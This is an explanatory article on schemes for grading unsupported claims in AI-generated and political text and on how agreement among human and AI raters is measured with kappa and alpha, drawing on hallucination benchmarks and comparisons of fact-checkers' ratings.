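# Grading unsupported claims: can human and AI raters do it reliably?

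## What grades of unsupported claim are there?

An unsupported claim is a statement that goes beyond its evidence. Newspapers employ fact-checkers to find such claims in political speech, researchers hire annotators to find them in machine-written summaries, and developers increasingly use language models to find them. The simplest grading scheme has two grades, supported and unsupported. Many schemes have more because a statement can go beyond its evidence in different ways.

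A two-sentence source is enough to show them:

> The team met on Tuesday and tested the pump three times. It failed once.

Suppose someone summarises this note and writes four things that are not in it.

- "The pump worked twice" is an *inference*. The note does not state it, but it follows.
- "The team tested the pump under heavy load" is an *embellishment*, a plausible detail that the note neither states nor implies.
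- "The team was privately disappointed" is *unverifiable*. The evidence available to the rater cannot settle it either way.
- "The pump failed twice" is *false*. The note contradicts it.

Even these simple cases depend on reading the note as an ordinary reader would. In strict logic, a pump that failed twice also failed once, so the note rules out two failures only if "once" means "exactly once". Van Deemter (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Defining Hallucination*, asks evaluators to read texts in this ordinary way, including their implied meanings. The inference depends on the same reading, and also on the assumption that a pump that does not fail a test has worked.

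The four grades describe two different things, so they can't be ranked on one scale from nearly fine to plainly bad. Inference and embellishment describe how a claim relates to its source, while unverifiable and false describe how it relates to all the evidence there is. Suppose the team also kept a log, which records a heavy load in every test. The heavy-load claim is then true, but it is still an embellishment of the note because nothing in the note supports it. Or suppose the note is wrong and the pump failed all three times. "The pump worked twice" is then false, though it still follows from the note. A rater who has only the note could fairly call the heavy-load claim both an embellishment and unverifiable.

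### Faithfulness and factuality

Researchers distinguish *faithfulness*, whether a text stays within what its source supports, from *factuality*, whether it is true of the world regardless of its source. In *HalluLens*, a benchmark of language-model errors, Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) give an example of each without the other. In the first, a model whose training data stops in September 2023 gives Tokyo as the host of the latest Summer Olympics. By late 2024 that answer is wrong, but it agrees with the training data. In the second, a model is given a document that places the 2024 Olympics on Mars, and a user asks where, according to the document, they took place. The model answers Paris, which is true but unfaithful. Bang and colleagues reserve the word "hallucination", the field's usual term for content that a model makes up, for the second kind of error.

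Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026) state the two criteria precisely in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*. Let R be the reference text and c a claim in an answer, and let R ⊨ c mean that R gives sufficient evidence for c.

- An answer fails on faithfulness if it contains any claim c for which R ⊭ c.
- An answer fails on factual correctness if it contains any claim c for which R ⊨ ¬c, or any specific factual claim that is untrue.

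The criteria agree on wrong answers, correct answers with nothing added, and correct answers with a false detail added, but they disagree on correct answers with a true detail that the reference lacks. The heavy-load claim is an example once the log confirms it.

That seemingly rare case decided most of the results in their experiment. Human annotators judged the factual correctness of 900 answers that three small models had given to quiz-style questions, and larger models then judged the same answers. When the prompt described faithfulness, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 agreed with the humans at a kappa of between 0.02 and 0.31, depending on which model had written the answers. Kappa corrects agreement for chance, with 1 meaning perfect agreement and 0 meaning the agreement expected by chance. When the prompt described factual correctness, kappa rose to between 0.62 and 0.78. On one set of 300 answers,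 the faithfulness prompt produced 144 false alarms and no missed errors.

Scores for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 barely changed, from 0.69–0.74 to 0.71–0.76, so it seems to have judged factual correctness under the first prompt too. This doesn't make GPT-5.4 a poor judge of faithfulness, because the human labels measured only factual correctness and GPT-5.4 may have answered the question it was asked. But questions about faithfulness and factual correctness yield the same one-word label. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) therefore concludes that score differences across hallucination benchmarks partly reflect different definitions.

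### An older split, and how it drifted

*On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) divided hallucinations by where the material came from. Annotators compared 500 BBC articles with one-sentence summaries, some by journalists and some by four summarisation systems. An *intrinsic* hallucination misuses the document's own material. For example, one article described Sadiq Khan as a candidate's main rival for mayor of London, but one system's summary called him a "former London mayor". An *extrinsic* hallucination adds material from outside the document, such as the first name "Nigel" or the year "2016". Paraphrases and inferences did not count as hallucinations.

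The year was correct, and Maynez and colleagues called such additions factual hallucinations, which they were willing to accept in a good summary. Accepting them would have made little difference to the ratings of 2020 systems, because over 90% of the extrinsic hallucinations were erroneous. That figure is now out of date. It is still relevant that about 77% of the journalists' own summaries contained hallucinations, nearly all of them extrinsic. These summaries were introductions to the articles and often contained true information that the articles did not repeat, so a rater with a strict supported/unsupported rule would have failed most of them.

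The meanings of "intrinsic" and "extrinsic" have since changed. Van Deemter quotes a 2023 survey by Ji and colleagues in which "intrinsic" means that the output contradicts the source, and "extrinsic" means that the source neither supports nor contradicts the output. Bang and colleagues define an extrinsic hallucination as one inconsistent with the model's training data, so readers have to check which definition is being used.

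Van Deemter's own fix is to ask only logical questions: whether the output follows from the input, whether the input follows from the output, and whether they contradict each other. This is cleaner, and it deliberately leaves out real-world truth. Applied to the pump note, however, it sorts the four claims into only three categories. "The pump worked twice" follows from the note, "the pump failed twice" contradicts it, and the claims about the heavy load and the private disappointment are both logically independent of it. Those two differ in whether anybody could find out if they are true, which a rater can't determine by comparing them with the note.

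Van Deemter ran into the same difficulty in a pilot study of computer-generated advertisements. Some of the texts added remarks like "This place has an amazing atmosphere", which annotators had instructions to accept because they would be hard to prove false in court. Other texts added details that were highly probable, but not certain, given the input. Van Deemter leaves open whether those details are hallucinations.

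### The schemes in use

Fact-checkers grade claims by how true they are. The best-known American scales are PolitiFact's six ratings and The Washington Post's Pinocchios, defined in *About The Fact Checker*. The Post compares One, Two and Three Pinocchios to "mostly true", "half true" and "mostly false". The other pairings below are approximate.

| PolitiFact | Definition | Washington Post | Definition |
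|---|---|---|---|
| True | Accurate, with "nothing significant missing" | Geppetto Checkmark | "The truth, the whole truth, and nothing but the truth" |
| Mostly True | Accurate but "needs clarification or additional information" | One Pinocchio | "Some omissions and exaggerations, but no outright falsehoods" |
| Half True | Partially accurate but "leaves out important details or takes things out of context" | Two Pinocchios | "Significant omissions and/or exaggerations", perhaps with some factual error |
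| Mostly False | Has "an element of truth but ignores critical facts" | Three Pinocchios | "Significant factual error and/or obvious contradictions" |
| False | "Not accurate" | Four Pinocchios | "Whoppers" |
| Pants on Fire | "Not accurate and makes a ridiculous claim" | Four Pinocchios | "Whoppers" |

These look like straight lines from true to false, but they measure several things at once. The middle grades are largely about omission and misleading context, and only the element of ridicule separates Pants on Fire from False. The Post can give Three Pinocchios to a statement that is technically correct, and it admits that the line between Two and Three is a bit fuzzy. Labels can also change while the definition stays put: an earlier PolitiFact page has the wording for Mostly False under the name "Barely True". (The Pinocchios may be a closed chapter. Their longtime author, Glenn Kessler,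 took a buyout in the summer of 2025 and, according to TheWrap's *Washington Post Fact Checker Exits*, was not sure that the paper would fill the role.)

Neither scale has a grade for a claim that nobody can check. The Post limits itself to verifiable facts and can withhold judgement with a "Verdict Pending". It puts the burden of proof on the speaker, so a politician who cannot back up a statement may receive a poor rating even if no one has proved it wrong.

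Three-way schemes have a separate label for such claims. The usual labels are "supported", "refuted" and "not enough evidence", with small variations. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026), for example, human annotators chose between "supported", "not supported" and "cannot tell from evidence", and "not supported" meant that the evidence contradicted some part of the claim. But to compare the annotators with automatic checkers, the researchers counted "cannot tell" as unsupported, because the checkers do.

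Schemes for grading AI text tend to divide the middle ground between supported and contradicted claims to suit their task. *Defensive Writing in GPT Models* (2026), which checks claims about research against a sheet of reported results, labels overstatement separately from interpretation, meaning an explanation of a result that the reported results neither confirm nor refute. *The Personalization Mirage* (2026), which studies models that invent facts about their users, separates guesses based on a group stereotype from guesses with no basis. *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* (Ding, Luo and colleagues, 2025) has a separate category for summary sentences that can be verified only with outside knowledge.

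The scheme in *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), which covers claims that users make to chatbots, comes closest to reflecting the fact that grades do not all fall on a single scale. It places invalid, unsupported and contested claims on a spectrum of evidence, but treats unverifiable claims separately and also labels them as grounded or distorted.

The last column of the next table shows where each scheme would put the heavy-load claim if the rater had only the pump note.

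| Family | Scheme | Grades | Heavy-load claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth scale | PolitiFact | Six, from True to Pants on Fire | No grade fits |
| Truth scale | The Washington Post | One to Four Pinocchios, Geppetto Checkmark, Verdict Pending | Verdict Pending |
| Three-way | *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* | Supported, not supported, cannot tell | Cannot tell |
| AI text | *Defensive Writing in GPT Models* | Supported, overstated, contradicted, interpretation, not covered | Not covered |
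| AI text | *The Personalization Mirage* | Grounded, reasonable, stereotype, fabricated | Fabricated |
| AI text | Ding and colleagues | Explicitly supported, implicitly supported, out-dependent, fabricated, contradicting, ambiguous | Fabricated |
| User claims | *From Preference Data to Personalization* | Valid, partially valid, invalid, unsupported, contested, religious or value-based, unverifiable | Unsupported |

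The same claim, on the same evidence, can fit both "cannot tell", which describes the rater's position, and "fabricated", which sounds like an accusation against the writer. Even a false claim is not necessarily a lie, because that depends on what the writer believed. The meaning of "embellishment" also varies. *SHAM-Bench* (2026), a benchmark that marks hallucinated spans of text, labels an added fact "unsupported detail" and uses "embellishment" only for language that adds no specific fact.

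### Why not just two labels?

A single "unsupported" label covers both sound deductions and inventions. An editor would leave "the pump worked twice" alone, ask where the heavy load came from, cut or attribute the private disappointment, and correct the number of failures. Giving all four the same label doesn't help the editor choose what to do. It can also make the reference labels used to test automatic detectors less reliable. *SHAM-Bench* found that some of the "hallucinations" its detectors had missed were acceptable paraphrases or modest inferences that arguably should never have been labeled as hallucinations.

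Sarkar, Poelitz and Kewenig (2026), in *From Binary Groundedness to Support Relations*, argue that the "supported" label hides just as much. They gave four commercial AI systems a report on a fictional company, Acme, and asked for its revenue. One system repeated the figure of $847.2 million, another quoted it with some surrounding words, and another rounded it to "over $847 million". The fourth reworded the sentence and treated "revenue" as the same as the report's "total revenue" without saying so. A binary check passes all four. If a user asks whether Acme is doing well, no single sentence in the report can support an answer, and the system has to decide what "doing well" means.

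Sarkar and colleagues want labels that show whether a source supports a claim by quotation, paraphrase, deduction or induction, or only with an added assumption. Suppose the source reads "The cat sat on the mat". If the question is where the cat sat, the answer "a mat" is a quotation. "The cat is able to sit" is a deduction, and "an animal sat on the mat" needs the added assumption that cats are animals. They worry that readers who see only "supported" will stop asking questions, even though a claim that depends on an assumption deserves a closer look than a quotation does. They are proposing a research programme and have not yet tested whether the labels would make readers look closer.

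Fact-checkers have a more practical reason for using grades. In Duke Reporters' Lab's *PolitiFact at 15* (2022), PolitiFact's founder defends the ratings as a service to people who won't read a thousand-word article, but concedes that reducing a complex check to "Half True" is subjective. Brooks Jackson, co-founder of the rival site FactCheck.org, had criticised "inflexible rating systems" for the same reason. Poynter, a journalism institute, adds that a rating forces the reporter to reach a conclusion.

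Sarkar and colleagues raise the same difficulty about their own categories. Almost any inference needs some unstated premise, so the label for claims that depend on an assumption could cover most of the claims meant for other labels. "The pump worked twice" would qualify, because it depends on the assumption that a test without a failure is a success. They also expect that annotators would be unable to apply a scheme with too many fine distinctions, and they leave open how few labels a scheme could have and still be useful.

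## How is agreement measured, and does it fall with more grades?

To test whether raters can apply a scheme with many grades, researchers can have two raters grade the same claims independently and count how often their grades match. The share of matches is the *raw agreement*. It is easy to understand, but it can be high even when one rater assigns grades without judging the claims.

*Measurement in Health and Disease*, a statistics teaching page from the University of York, gives an invented example with 100 cases. Observer A answers "yes" to 20 and "no" to 80. Observer B also answers "yes" to 20, while Observer C answers "no" to all 100. B and C each match A on 80 cases, so raw agreement is 80% for both pairs, even though C could have answered without looking at the cases. Similarly, a rater who marked every claim in a mostly accurate summary as supported could reach high raw agreement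 without checking any of them.

### Cohen's kappa

Kappa, the chance-corrected measure used earlier, comes from a formula that Jacob Cohen published in 1960:

κ = (p − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here p is the raw agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance, if each rater assigned grades at random but used each grade as often as before. The chance that both raters give a particular grade is the product of their shares for that grade, and pₑ is the sum of these products. The top of the fraction is the agreement beyond chance, and the bottom is the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. Observers A and C have pₑ = (0.2 × 0) + (0.8 × 1) = 0.8, so their kappa is 0. Observers A and B have pₑ = 0.68 and a kappa of 0.375. Kappa is negative if raters agree less often than expected by chance.

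In this invented example, two raters grade 100 claims as supported, inference, embellishment or false. The scale omits "unverifiable" because it has no natural place in this order.

| Rater A's grade | B: supported | B: inference | B: embellishment | B: false | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supported | 40 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 45 |
| Inference | 5 | 12 | 6 | 0 | 23 |
| Embellishment | 1 | 7 | 10 | 2 | 20 |
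| False | 0 | 0 | 2 | 10 | 12 |
| Total | 46 | 23 | 19 | 12 | 100 |

The matches on the diagonal add up to 40 + 12 + 10 + 10 = 72, so p = 0.72. Chance agreement is (0.45 × 0.46) + (0.23 × 0.23) + (0.20 × 0.19) + (0.12 × 0.12) = 0.31. Kappa is (0.72 − 0.31) / (1 − 0.31) = 0.59.

A researcher who finds 0.59 disappointing can merge grades and calculate again. There are three places to cut the list in two.

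| Cut | Raw agreement | Chance agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supported against the rest | 0.89 | 0.50 | 0.78 |
| Supported or inference against embellishment or false | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.65 |
| False against the rest | 0.96 | 0.79 | 0.81 |

Every cut gives a higher kappa than the four grades did. These raters largely agree about which claims are supported and which are false. Agreement is weaker at the middle cut, between inference and embellishment, and even its kappa of 0.65 overstates how well they agree on that distinction. Of the 85 matches, 50 are claims that both raters called supported or both called false, which are far from that boundary.

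Both raters labeled the same 35 claims as either an inference or an embellishment. They chose the same label for 22 of them, or 63%, when chance would give 50%, and kappa is about 0.26. A single overall figure, whether 0.59 or 0.78, can therefore hide weak agreement on the difference between an inference and an embellishment. Readers can detect this only if the researchers publish the full table.

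The 0.26 is imprecise. By the standard-error formula in *Measurement in Health and Disease*, its 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.07 to 0.58, so a real study with these numbers couldn't rule out that the raters were guessing. The interval is wide because only a third of the hundred claims bear on the difficult distinction. A study of that distinction would need to collect borderline claims on purpose.

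### Counting near misses

Plain kappa penalizes mixing up an inference with an embellishment as much as mixing up a supported claim with a false one. *Weighted kappa* gives each kind of disagreement its own penalty. With linear weights, the penalty is the number of steps between the two grades. With quadratic weights, it is the square of that number, so grades one, two and three steps apart get penalties of 1, 4 and 9. Weighted kappa is 1 minus the ratio of the total penalty to the penalty expected by chance.

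In the invented table, 26 claims are one step apart, two claims are two steps apart and none are three steps apart. The quadratic penalty is 26 + 8 = 34, against about 226 by chance, which gives a weighted kappa of 0.85. Linear weights give 0.74. (The linear figure is always an average of the kappas at the separate cuts, weighted by how much disagreement chance would produce at each.)

The same ratings have now produced 0.59, 0.74 and 0.85. *Measurement in Health and Disease* advises researchers to choose their weights in advance and state them, but says people probably use their software's default.

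Weighting also requires the grades to have an order, and grades of unsupported claims don't really have one. Applying quadratic weights to this table assumes that confusing an inference with an embellishment is a small error. That may be fine for estimating how accurate a summary is, but it could be the error that matters most if the question is whether the writer made something up.

### More than two raters

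*Fleiss' kappa* extends the idea to larger groups of raters. The researcher calculates the share of rater pairs that agree on each claim and averages it over the claims. To estimate chance agreement, the researcher pools all the grades, squares each grade's share of the total and adds the squares. In an example from *Measurement in Health and Disease*, ten psychological analysts classified 40 remarks as coming from an "adult", a "parent" or a "child", and their kappa was 0.43. The basic version ignores which rater gave which grade and counts all disagreements equally.

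*Krippendorff's alpha* is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. It works for any number of raters, even if some of them skipped some claims, and the researcher chooses how far apart to count each pair of grades. On the invented table, alpha is 0.59 if all disagreements count the same and 0.85 if they are weighted by squared distance, the same values that kappa gave. In cases like this, the choice of coefficient matters far less than the choice of how heavily to count small disagreements.

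### When one label is rare

Suppose two raters label 100 claims as supported or unsupported and match on 90 of them. If each rater uses the two labels equally often, chance agreement is 0.50 and kappa is 0.80. If each rater instead calls 90 claims supported and 10 unsupported, chance agreement rises to 0.82 and kappa drops to 0.44, a change statisticians call the *prevalence effect*.

The drop is partly justified. In the lopsided case, both raters flagged the same five claims, and each flagged five more that the other passed. They agreed on only a third of the 15 claims that either of them flagged. Raw agreement doesn't show this because most of the 90 matches are claims that were easy to pass.

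But kappa can also fall when the raters are no worse at their job. *Measurement in Health and Disease* shows this with a simple model. Let s be the share of claims that really are unsupported, and let q be the probability that a rater labels a claim correctly, whatever the claim. Then

κ = s(1 − s) / [ s(1 − s) + q(1 − q) / (1 − 2q)² ]

If raters are each right 95% of the time, their raw agreement is 90.5% however common unsupported claims are, but kappa falls from 0.81 when half of the claims are unsupported to 0.61 when a tenth are and 0.25 when one in fifty is. These figures come from a model that assumes supported and unsupported claims are equally easy to label, which is a very strong assumption according to the page that presents the model.

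Kappas from different studies are hard to compare because kappa depends partly on how common bad answers are. Researchers often build test sets with equal numbers of good and bad answers, and the same raters would get a lower kappa on ordinary text, where bad answers are rare. As a writer or model improves, there are fewer unsupported claims to find, so kappa can fall even though the raters have not changed.

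### What counts as a good kappa?

Papers often describe their kappas as "moderate" or "substantial". These labels come from Landis and Koch's *The Measurement of Observer Agreement for Categorical Data* (1977), which called negative values poor, 0–0.20 slight, 0.21–0.40 fair, 0.41–0.60 moderate, 0.61–0.80 substantial and anything higher almost perfect.

Landis and Koch named levels of agreement to describe the results of one worked example. Two neurologists, one in Winnipeg and one in New Orleans, read the records of 149 Winnipeg patients and 69 New Orleans patients and graded each case as certain, probable, possible or doubtful multiple sclerosis. They gave the same grade to 43% of the Winnipeg patients, for a kappa of 0.21. Much of the disagreement came from different thresholds. The Winnipeg neurologist called 84 of those patients certain cases, while the New Orleans neurologist called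 only 44 certain. When Landis and Koch merged "certain" with "probable", kappa rose to 0.33, and when they also merged "possible" with "doubtful", it reached 0.41.

They described their own bands as "clearly arbitrary" but useful as benchmarks for discussing this example. The paper does not base the cut-offs on the consequences of a wrong diagnosis or a wrong fact-check. Later writers have also changed the labels. *Measurement in Health and Disease* calls 0.15 "poor" instead of "slight" and 0.70 "good" instead of "substantial", and it adds that the agreement a study needs depends on what the ratings are for.

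In the invented table, the band assigned to the two raters' agreement depends on which grades are compared and how disagreements are weighted. Their agreement is "moderate" on four grades, "substantial" on supported against the rest, "almost perfect" with quadratic weights, and only "fair" on inference against embellishment.

### Agreement and correctness

All of these statistics measure *reliability*, which is whether raters agree with each other. *Validity* is whether their labels measure what they are supposed to measure. A scheme can be reliable without being valid. For example, "The pump worked twice" is an inference from the pump note, but two raters who believe that anything not stated word for word is an embellishment will agree perfectly on the wrong label.

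If each claim has one correct grade, disagreement limits how accurate the raters can be on average. They disagreed on 13 of the 35 difficult claims in the table, and each time at most one of them was right, so their average accuracy on the 35 claims can't be higher than 81%.

To test validity, researchers must compare the labels with a standard, such as an expert's verdict or a grade that raters settled on after discussion, though that standard can also be wrong. Papers may use "agreement" both for how closely raters match experts and for how closely they match each other, but these are different measures.

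### What merging does to kappa

Merging grades can never reduce raw agreement, because it turns some mismatches into matches and keeps the existing matches. But it also raises chance agreement, so kappa can rise or fall. *Measurement in Health and Disease* reports data showing both outcomes. A family doctor and a health visitor rated patients' health as poor, fair, good or excellent, with a kappa of 0.13. Merging "poor" with "fair" raised kappa to 0.19, and merging "good" with "excellent" as well raised it to 0.31. In another study, children answered a question about coughing on a form and again in an interview. Merging "no" with "don't know" raised raw agreement from 73% to 78%, but kappa fell from 0.41 to 0.39.

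Merging neighbouring grades tends to raise kappa when raters' mistakes fall between those grades, and to lower it when mistakes can land in any grade. Fact-checking researchers often count "cannot tell" as "unsupported", which is the same kind of merger as "don't know" with "no" in the cough example. It won't necessarily make the labels more reliable.

So adding grades doesn't have to lower kappa. If raters split one grade into two and always agreed on which of the two applied, raw agreement would stay the same, chance agreement would drop and kappa would rise. With inference and embellishment merged into one grade, the invented table has a kappa of 0.75. To keep kappa from falling after the split, the raters would have to agree on about 33 of the 35 difficult claims, but they agreed on 22.

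### Do real raters agree less on finer labels?

Two 2026 datasets allow a direct comparison, and in both, agreement falls when raters choose among more categories. *HalluTruthQA-4K* (Bekhouche, Bouchekif and colleagues, 2026) contains 4,000 answers that a language model gave to Arabic questions about Islamic knowledge, history, science and geography. An expert in each field marked the errors, and two trained research assistants then reviewed the experts' annotations. Agreement between experts and reviewers, measured by kappa, was 0.92 on whether an answer contained a hallucination, 0.86 on which of five broad types it was and 0.80 on which of 22 fine types.

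A kappa of 0.80 on 22 labels may overstate how reliably raters can apply fine grades, because the reviewers were checking records that already carried the expert's labels. A reviewer who sees an error labelled "wrong date" only has to find that label acceptable, whereas someone labelling from scratch might have chosen another. This can inflate agreement at every level, perhaps most for the fine types, where several labels may seem acceptable.

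Many of the 22 types are also easy to tell apart because they name what is wrong (a date, a place, a number) rather than how far a claim goes beyond its evidence. A few resemble the grades in the invented table, including "unsupported claim", "over-specific addition" and "fabricated explanation". Bekhouche and colleagues say that distinctions such as that between unsupported claims and over-specific additions need more detailed judgement, but they give no separate kappa for them. The type scores cover only records with type labels, so the fall from 0.92 to 0.80 was not measured on the same set of answers.

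*HIVE* (Zhao, Yu and Zhao, 2026) presents a tool for detecting wrong answers from language models, trained on labels from an automatic judge. To check those labels, two annotators independently graded 120 short answers without seeing the judge's decisions. They agreed on whether an answer was correct or incorrect 94.17% of the time, with a kappa of 0.883. They agreed less often when choosing among seven labels ("none" for a correct answer and six types of error), matching 83.33% of the time, with a kappa of 0.799.

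The sample is small, and the 95% confidence interval for the binary kappa runs from about 0.80 to 0.97, so the lower figure is right at its edge. The type figures are also hard to reconcile with a calculation over all 120 answers. About half of the answers were correct and should have had the label "none", which alone would make chance agreement about 25%. A raw agreement of 83.33% would then give a kappa of at most about 0.78, so the reported 0.799 may describe only the wrong answers.

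Validity fell along with reliability when the labels went from binary to error types. After the annotators settled their disagreements, the automatic judge's labels matched theirs on 92.5% of the binary decisions but 78.33% of the error types. Zhao and colleagues therefore rely on the binary label and treat the error types as extra diagnostic information.

### Longer scales for the same question

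In both of those studies, the finer labels also changed the question, because raters had to identify the kind of error. *Can The Crowd Identify Misinformation Objectively?* (Roitero, Soprano and colleagues, 2020) kept the question the same and changed only the number of possible answers. About 600 American crowd workers, who do small online tasks for pay, judged how true 180 statements by politicians were. PolitiFact was the source of 120 statements, and the other 60 came from an Australian fact-checking unit whose verdicts the researchers used on a three-level scale.

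Some workers rated statements on a three-level scale, others on a six-level scale, and others on a slider from 0 to 100. Ten workers judged each statement on each scale. They had to cite a web page as evidence, using a search engine that hid the fact-checkers' verdicts.

Scale length made almost no difference to agreement, which was poor on every scale (Krippendorff's alpha between 0.066 and 0.131). When Roitero and colleagues converted the longer scales into shorter ones, using many different cut points, alpha stayed between 0 and 0.15. Merging neighbouring levels should have raised alpha if the workers had agreed on the rough verdict and differed only on the exact level, so they disagreed on the rough verdict too.

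More workers failed the quality checks on the slider than on the three-level scale (22% compared with 12%), and fewer finished the task (25% compared with 35%). Those who finished often chose round numbers on the slider: 35% of the scores were multiples of ten, and 23% were exactly 0, 50 or 100. *The Many Dimensions of Truthfulness* (2021) reports that an earlier study by La Barbera and colleagues found that crowd workers prefer scales with fewer values.

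Merging grades did make the crowd's scores match the experts' verdicts more clearly. When Roitero and colleagues averaged the ten workers' scores for each statement, the averages rose with the experts' verdicts but did not distinguish neighbouring PolitiFact grades such as "False" and "Pants on Fire". After the researchers merged PolitiFact's six grades into two, the averages differed clearly between the true half and the false half on all three scales. This result concerns validity, because it compares the crowd with experts, and the workers still disagreed with each other as much as before.

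*In Crowd Veritas*, a doctoral thesis (Soprano, 2023), describes a follow-up with 60 statements about COVID-19, ten from each PolitiFact grade. Workers rated the statements on six levels, and agreement among them was somewhat better, at about 0.15 to 0.3 on alpha and a second measure. Of the ten ways to merge six ordered levels into three, only one raised agreement on both measures, and none of the five ways to merge them into two did. The one improvement may be due to chance, since it was the best of ten attempts. The merged scores matched PolitiFact's verdicts slightly less well than the original six-level scores had.

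Both experiments suggest that a coarser scale won't fix low agreement when raters disagree about the substance. They are weaker evidence about trained annotators, who might agree on the rough verdict and differ only on the finer one, as the pair in the invented table do.

Averaging made the crowd's judgements more reliable. Soprano ran the COVID-19 task again a month later with new workers. Individual judgements from the two rounds correlated at only 0.33, but the averages of ten workers correlated at 0.87. However, averaging requires an ordered scale, such as one from "false" to "true". Unordered grades such as "inference" and "embellishment" have no meaningful midpoint, so raters would have to take a majority vote instead. In both experiments, majority votes matched the experts less well than averages did.

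## Do professional fact-checkers give the same grades?

Professional fact-checkers agree more often than the crowd workers who rated politicians' statements, most of whom could not agree even on a rough verdict. When two fact-checkers grade the same item, they choose the same grade about two-thirds of the time and rarely choose grades at opposite ends of the scale.

Researchers have measured agreement between fact-checkers by comparing the verdicts that different outlets published on the same statement, or by hiring several fact-checkers to grade the same items independently. At first sight, the two methods seem to give conflicting results. One comparison of published verdicts found only one real conflict among 749 shared claims, while three fact-checkers working independently all chose the same label for just under half of the articles they read.

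### PolitiFact and The Washington Post

Lim (2018), in *Checking how fact-checkers check*, compared the two best-known American rating scales on statements by candidates in the 2016 presidential race. PolitiFact had published 1,178 checks of these statements and The Washington Post 325, but only 77 statements appeared in both sets. Two raters used the checks' titles to identify those about the same statement and put those about merely similar statements in a separate "murky" category.

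The outlets gave the same rating to 49 of the 77 statements (64%), close ratings to another 22, and ratings further apart to the other six. They agreed fairly well on obvious truths and outright falsehoods, but much less on statements around "Half True" and "Mostly False". Lim partly blames politicians, who can word a claim so ambiguously that fact-checkers struggle to establish what it means.

Sources report two different kappas for this comparison. The abstract of Lim's 2017 draft, which appears in Marginal Revolution's *Checking how fact-checkers check?* (2017), gave 0.52 and called this much lower than social scientists accept when they code data. The published paper's abstract gives no kappa and has a milder conclusion. *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds* (Allen, Arechar and colleagues, 2021) cites the published paper for 0.47, while *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language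 Models* (2026) cites it for 0.52. The draft used a slightly smaller set of statements, which might explain the difference. The difference matters little, because with 77 statements the 95% confidence interval extends roughly 0.15 either side of both figures.

### Do the two scales line up?

Lim's draft reported that 14 of the 70 statements that both outlets had rated received completely opposite ratings, and it attracted headlines such as "Great, Even Fact-Checkers Can't Agree On What Is True". Poynter (2017) went through the draft's tables and found no such case. Lim had converted both outlets' scales to five steps, and no statement had the top rating from one outlet and either of the bottom two from the other.

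The "opposites" appeared when Lim merged each scale into two halves, with "Half True" and "Two Pinocchios" in the upper half and "Mostly False" and "Three Pinocchios" in the lower. In four cases PolitiFact had chosen "Mostly False" and the Post "Two Pinocchios", and in three more PolitiFact had chosen "Half True" and the Post "Three Pinocchios". Both pairs are neighbouring grades on either side of the cut. Merging grades usually hides small disagreements, but a cut through the middle of the scale turns small disagreements there into total ones, and these two outlets disagreed most in the middle.

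The comparison also assumes that each grade on one scale matches exactly one grade on the other. Angie Holan, then PolitiFact's editor, told Poynter that this was "overly rigid". In Holan's view, One Pinocchio could correspond to either "Mostly True" or "Half True", and Two Pinocchios to either "Half True" or "Mostly False". If so, the four cases where one grade was "Mostly False" and the other was "Two Pinocchios" were not disagreements.

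Michelle Amazeen, a communications scholar, had run into the same problem when comparing fact-checks of television advertisements from the 2008 and 2012 presidential campaigns. The outlets' rating scales matched so poorly that Amazeen treated all degrees of inaccuracy alike and asked only whether the outlets had found a claim inaccurate. On that question they were highly consistent. The American Press Institute's *Fact-checker agreement during U.S. presidential campaigns* covers 150 claims in 65 advertisements from the same two campaigns. Every combination of FactCheck.org, PolitiFact and the Post agreed on at least 95% of the claims they had all checked.

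Some of that agreement comes from the scoring. Fact-checkers mostly pick claims that look doubtful, and two outlets that each found fault with 90% of claims would match 82% of the time by chance. At that rate, 95% agreement would still give a kappa of about 0.72. The advertisement data are decent evidence that outlets rarely disagree about whether something is wrong with a claim, but they can't show whether the outlets agree on how wrong it is.

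Mismatched scales could also have lowered Lim's kappa, even if both outlets judged consistently. If the Post were always one grade harsher than PolitiFact, kappa would be poor, as it was for the two neurologists with different thresholds, but anyone who knew about the difference could convert one outlet's grades into the other's. A correlation is a better test here because it ignores a constant difference in strictness and measures only whether the two sets of grades rise and fall together.

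### How false is a false statement?

Markowitz, Levine and colleagues (2023), in *Cross-checking journalistic fact-checkers*, calculated that correlation for statements Donald Trump made during his first presidential term. The Post supplied its database of 30,573 false or misleading Trump statements. Two coders searched it for 513 statements that PolitiFact had rated "Half True" or worse, and found about 77% of them. The researchers had grades from both outlets for 109 statements.

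The correlation between the two sets of grades was 0.45, where 1 would mean that they rose and fell together perfectly. So a constant difference in strictness can't explain all the disagreement. PolitiFact's extra grade for ridiculous claims, "Pants on Fire," can't explain it all either, because counting it as "False" left the correlation at 0.45.

As in Lim's data, the outlets disagreed mainly about statements in the middle of the scale. They agreed almost perfectly on "Pants on Fire" statements and progressively less on milder ones. Statements that PolitiFact rated "Half True" had a "seemingly random distribution of Pinocchios". Most conflicting ratings differed by one category, and only six differed by two.

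One of the wider gaps concerned Trump's claim to have won awards for environmental protection. Trump had donated land in New York State after a golf course planned for it was not built, and he won a personal award for the gift. PolitiFact rated the claim "Half True", and the Post gave it Four Pinocchios. The outlets could agree on all of these facts and still differ on how much credit a claim deserves for a small element of truth.

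The Post supplied only statements with Two, Three or Four Pinocchios, so the sample has none that the newspaper considered true or only slightly misleading. This probably lowers the correlation, because it removes the easy agreements on true statements and leaves only degrees of falsehood to distinguish. Allen and colleagues cite a higher correlation, 0.66, from Amazeen's comparison of FactCheck.org with PolitiFact.

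The same gap in the data makes the outlets look more consistent on whether statements were false at all, because the main comparison included only statements that both had faulted. About 35% of PolitiFact's "Half True" statements were missing from the database, compared with about 20% of those with harsher ratings. The Post may have been more lenient on some of the missing statements, giving them One Pinocchio or accepting them as true, or it may never have checked them.

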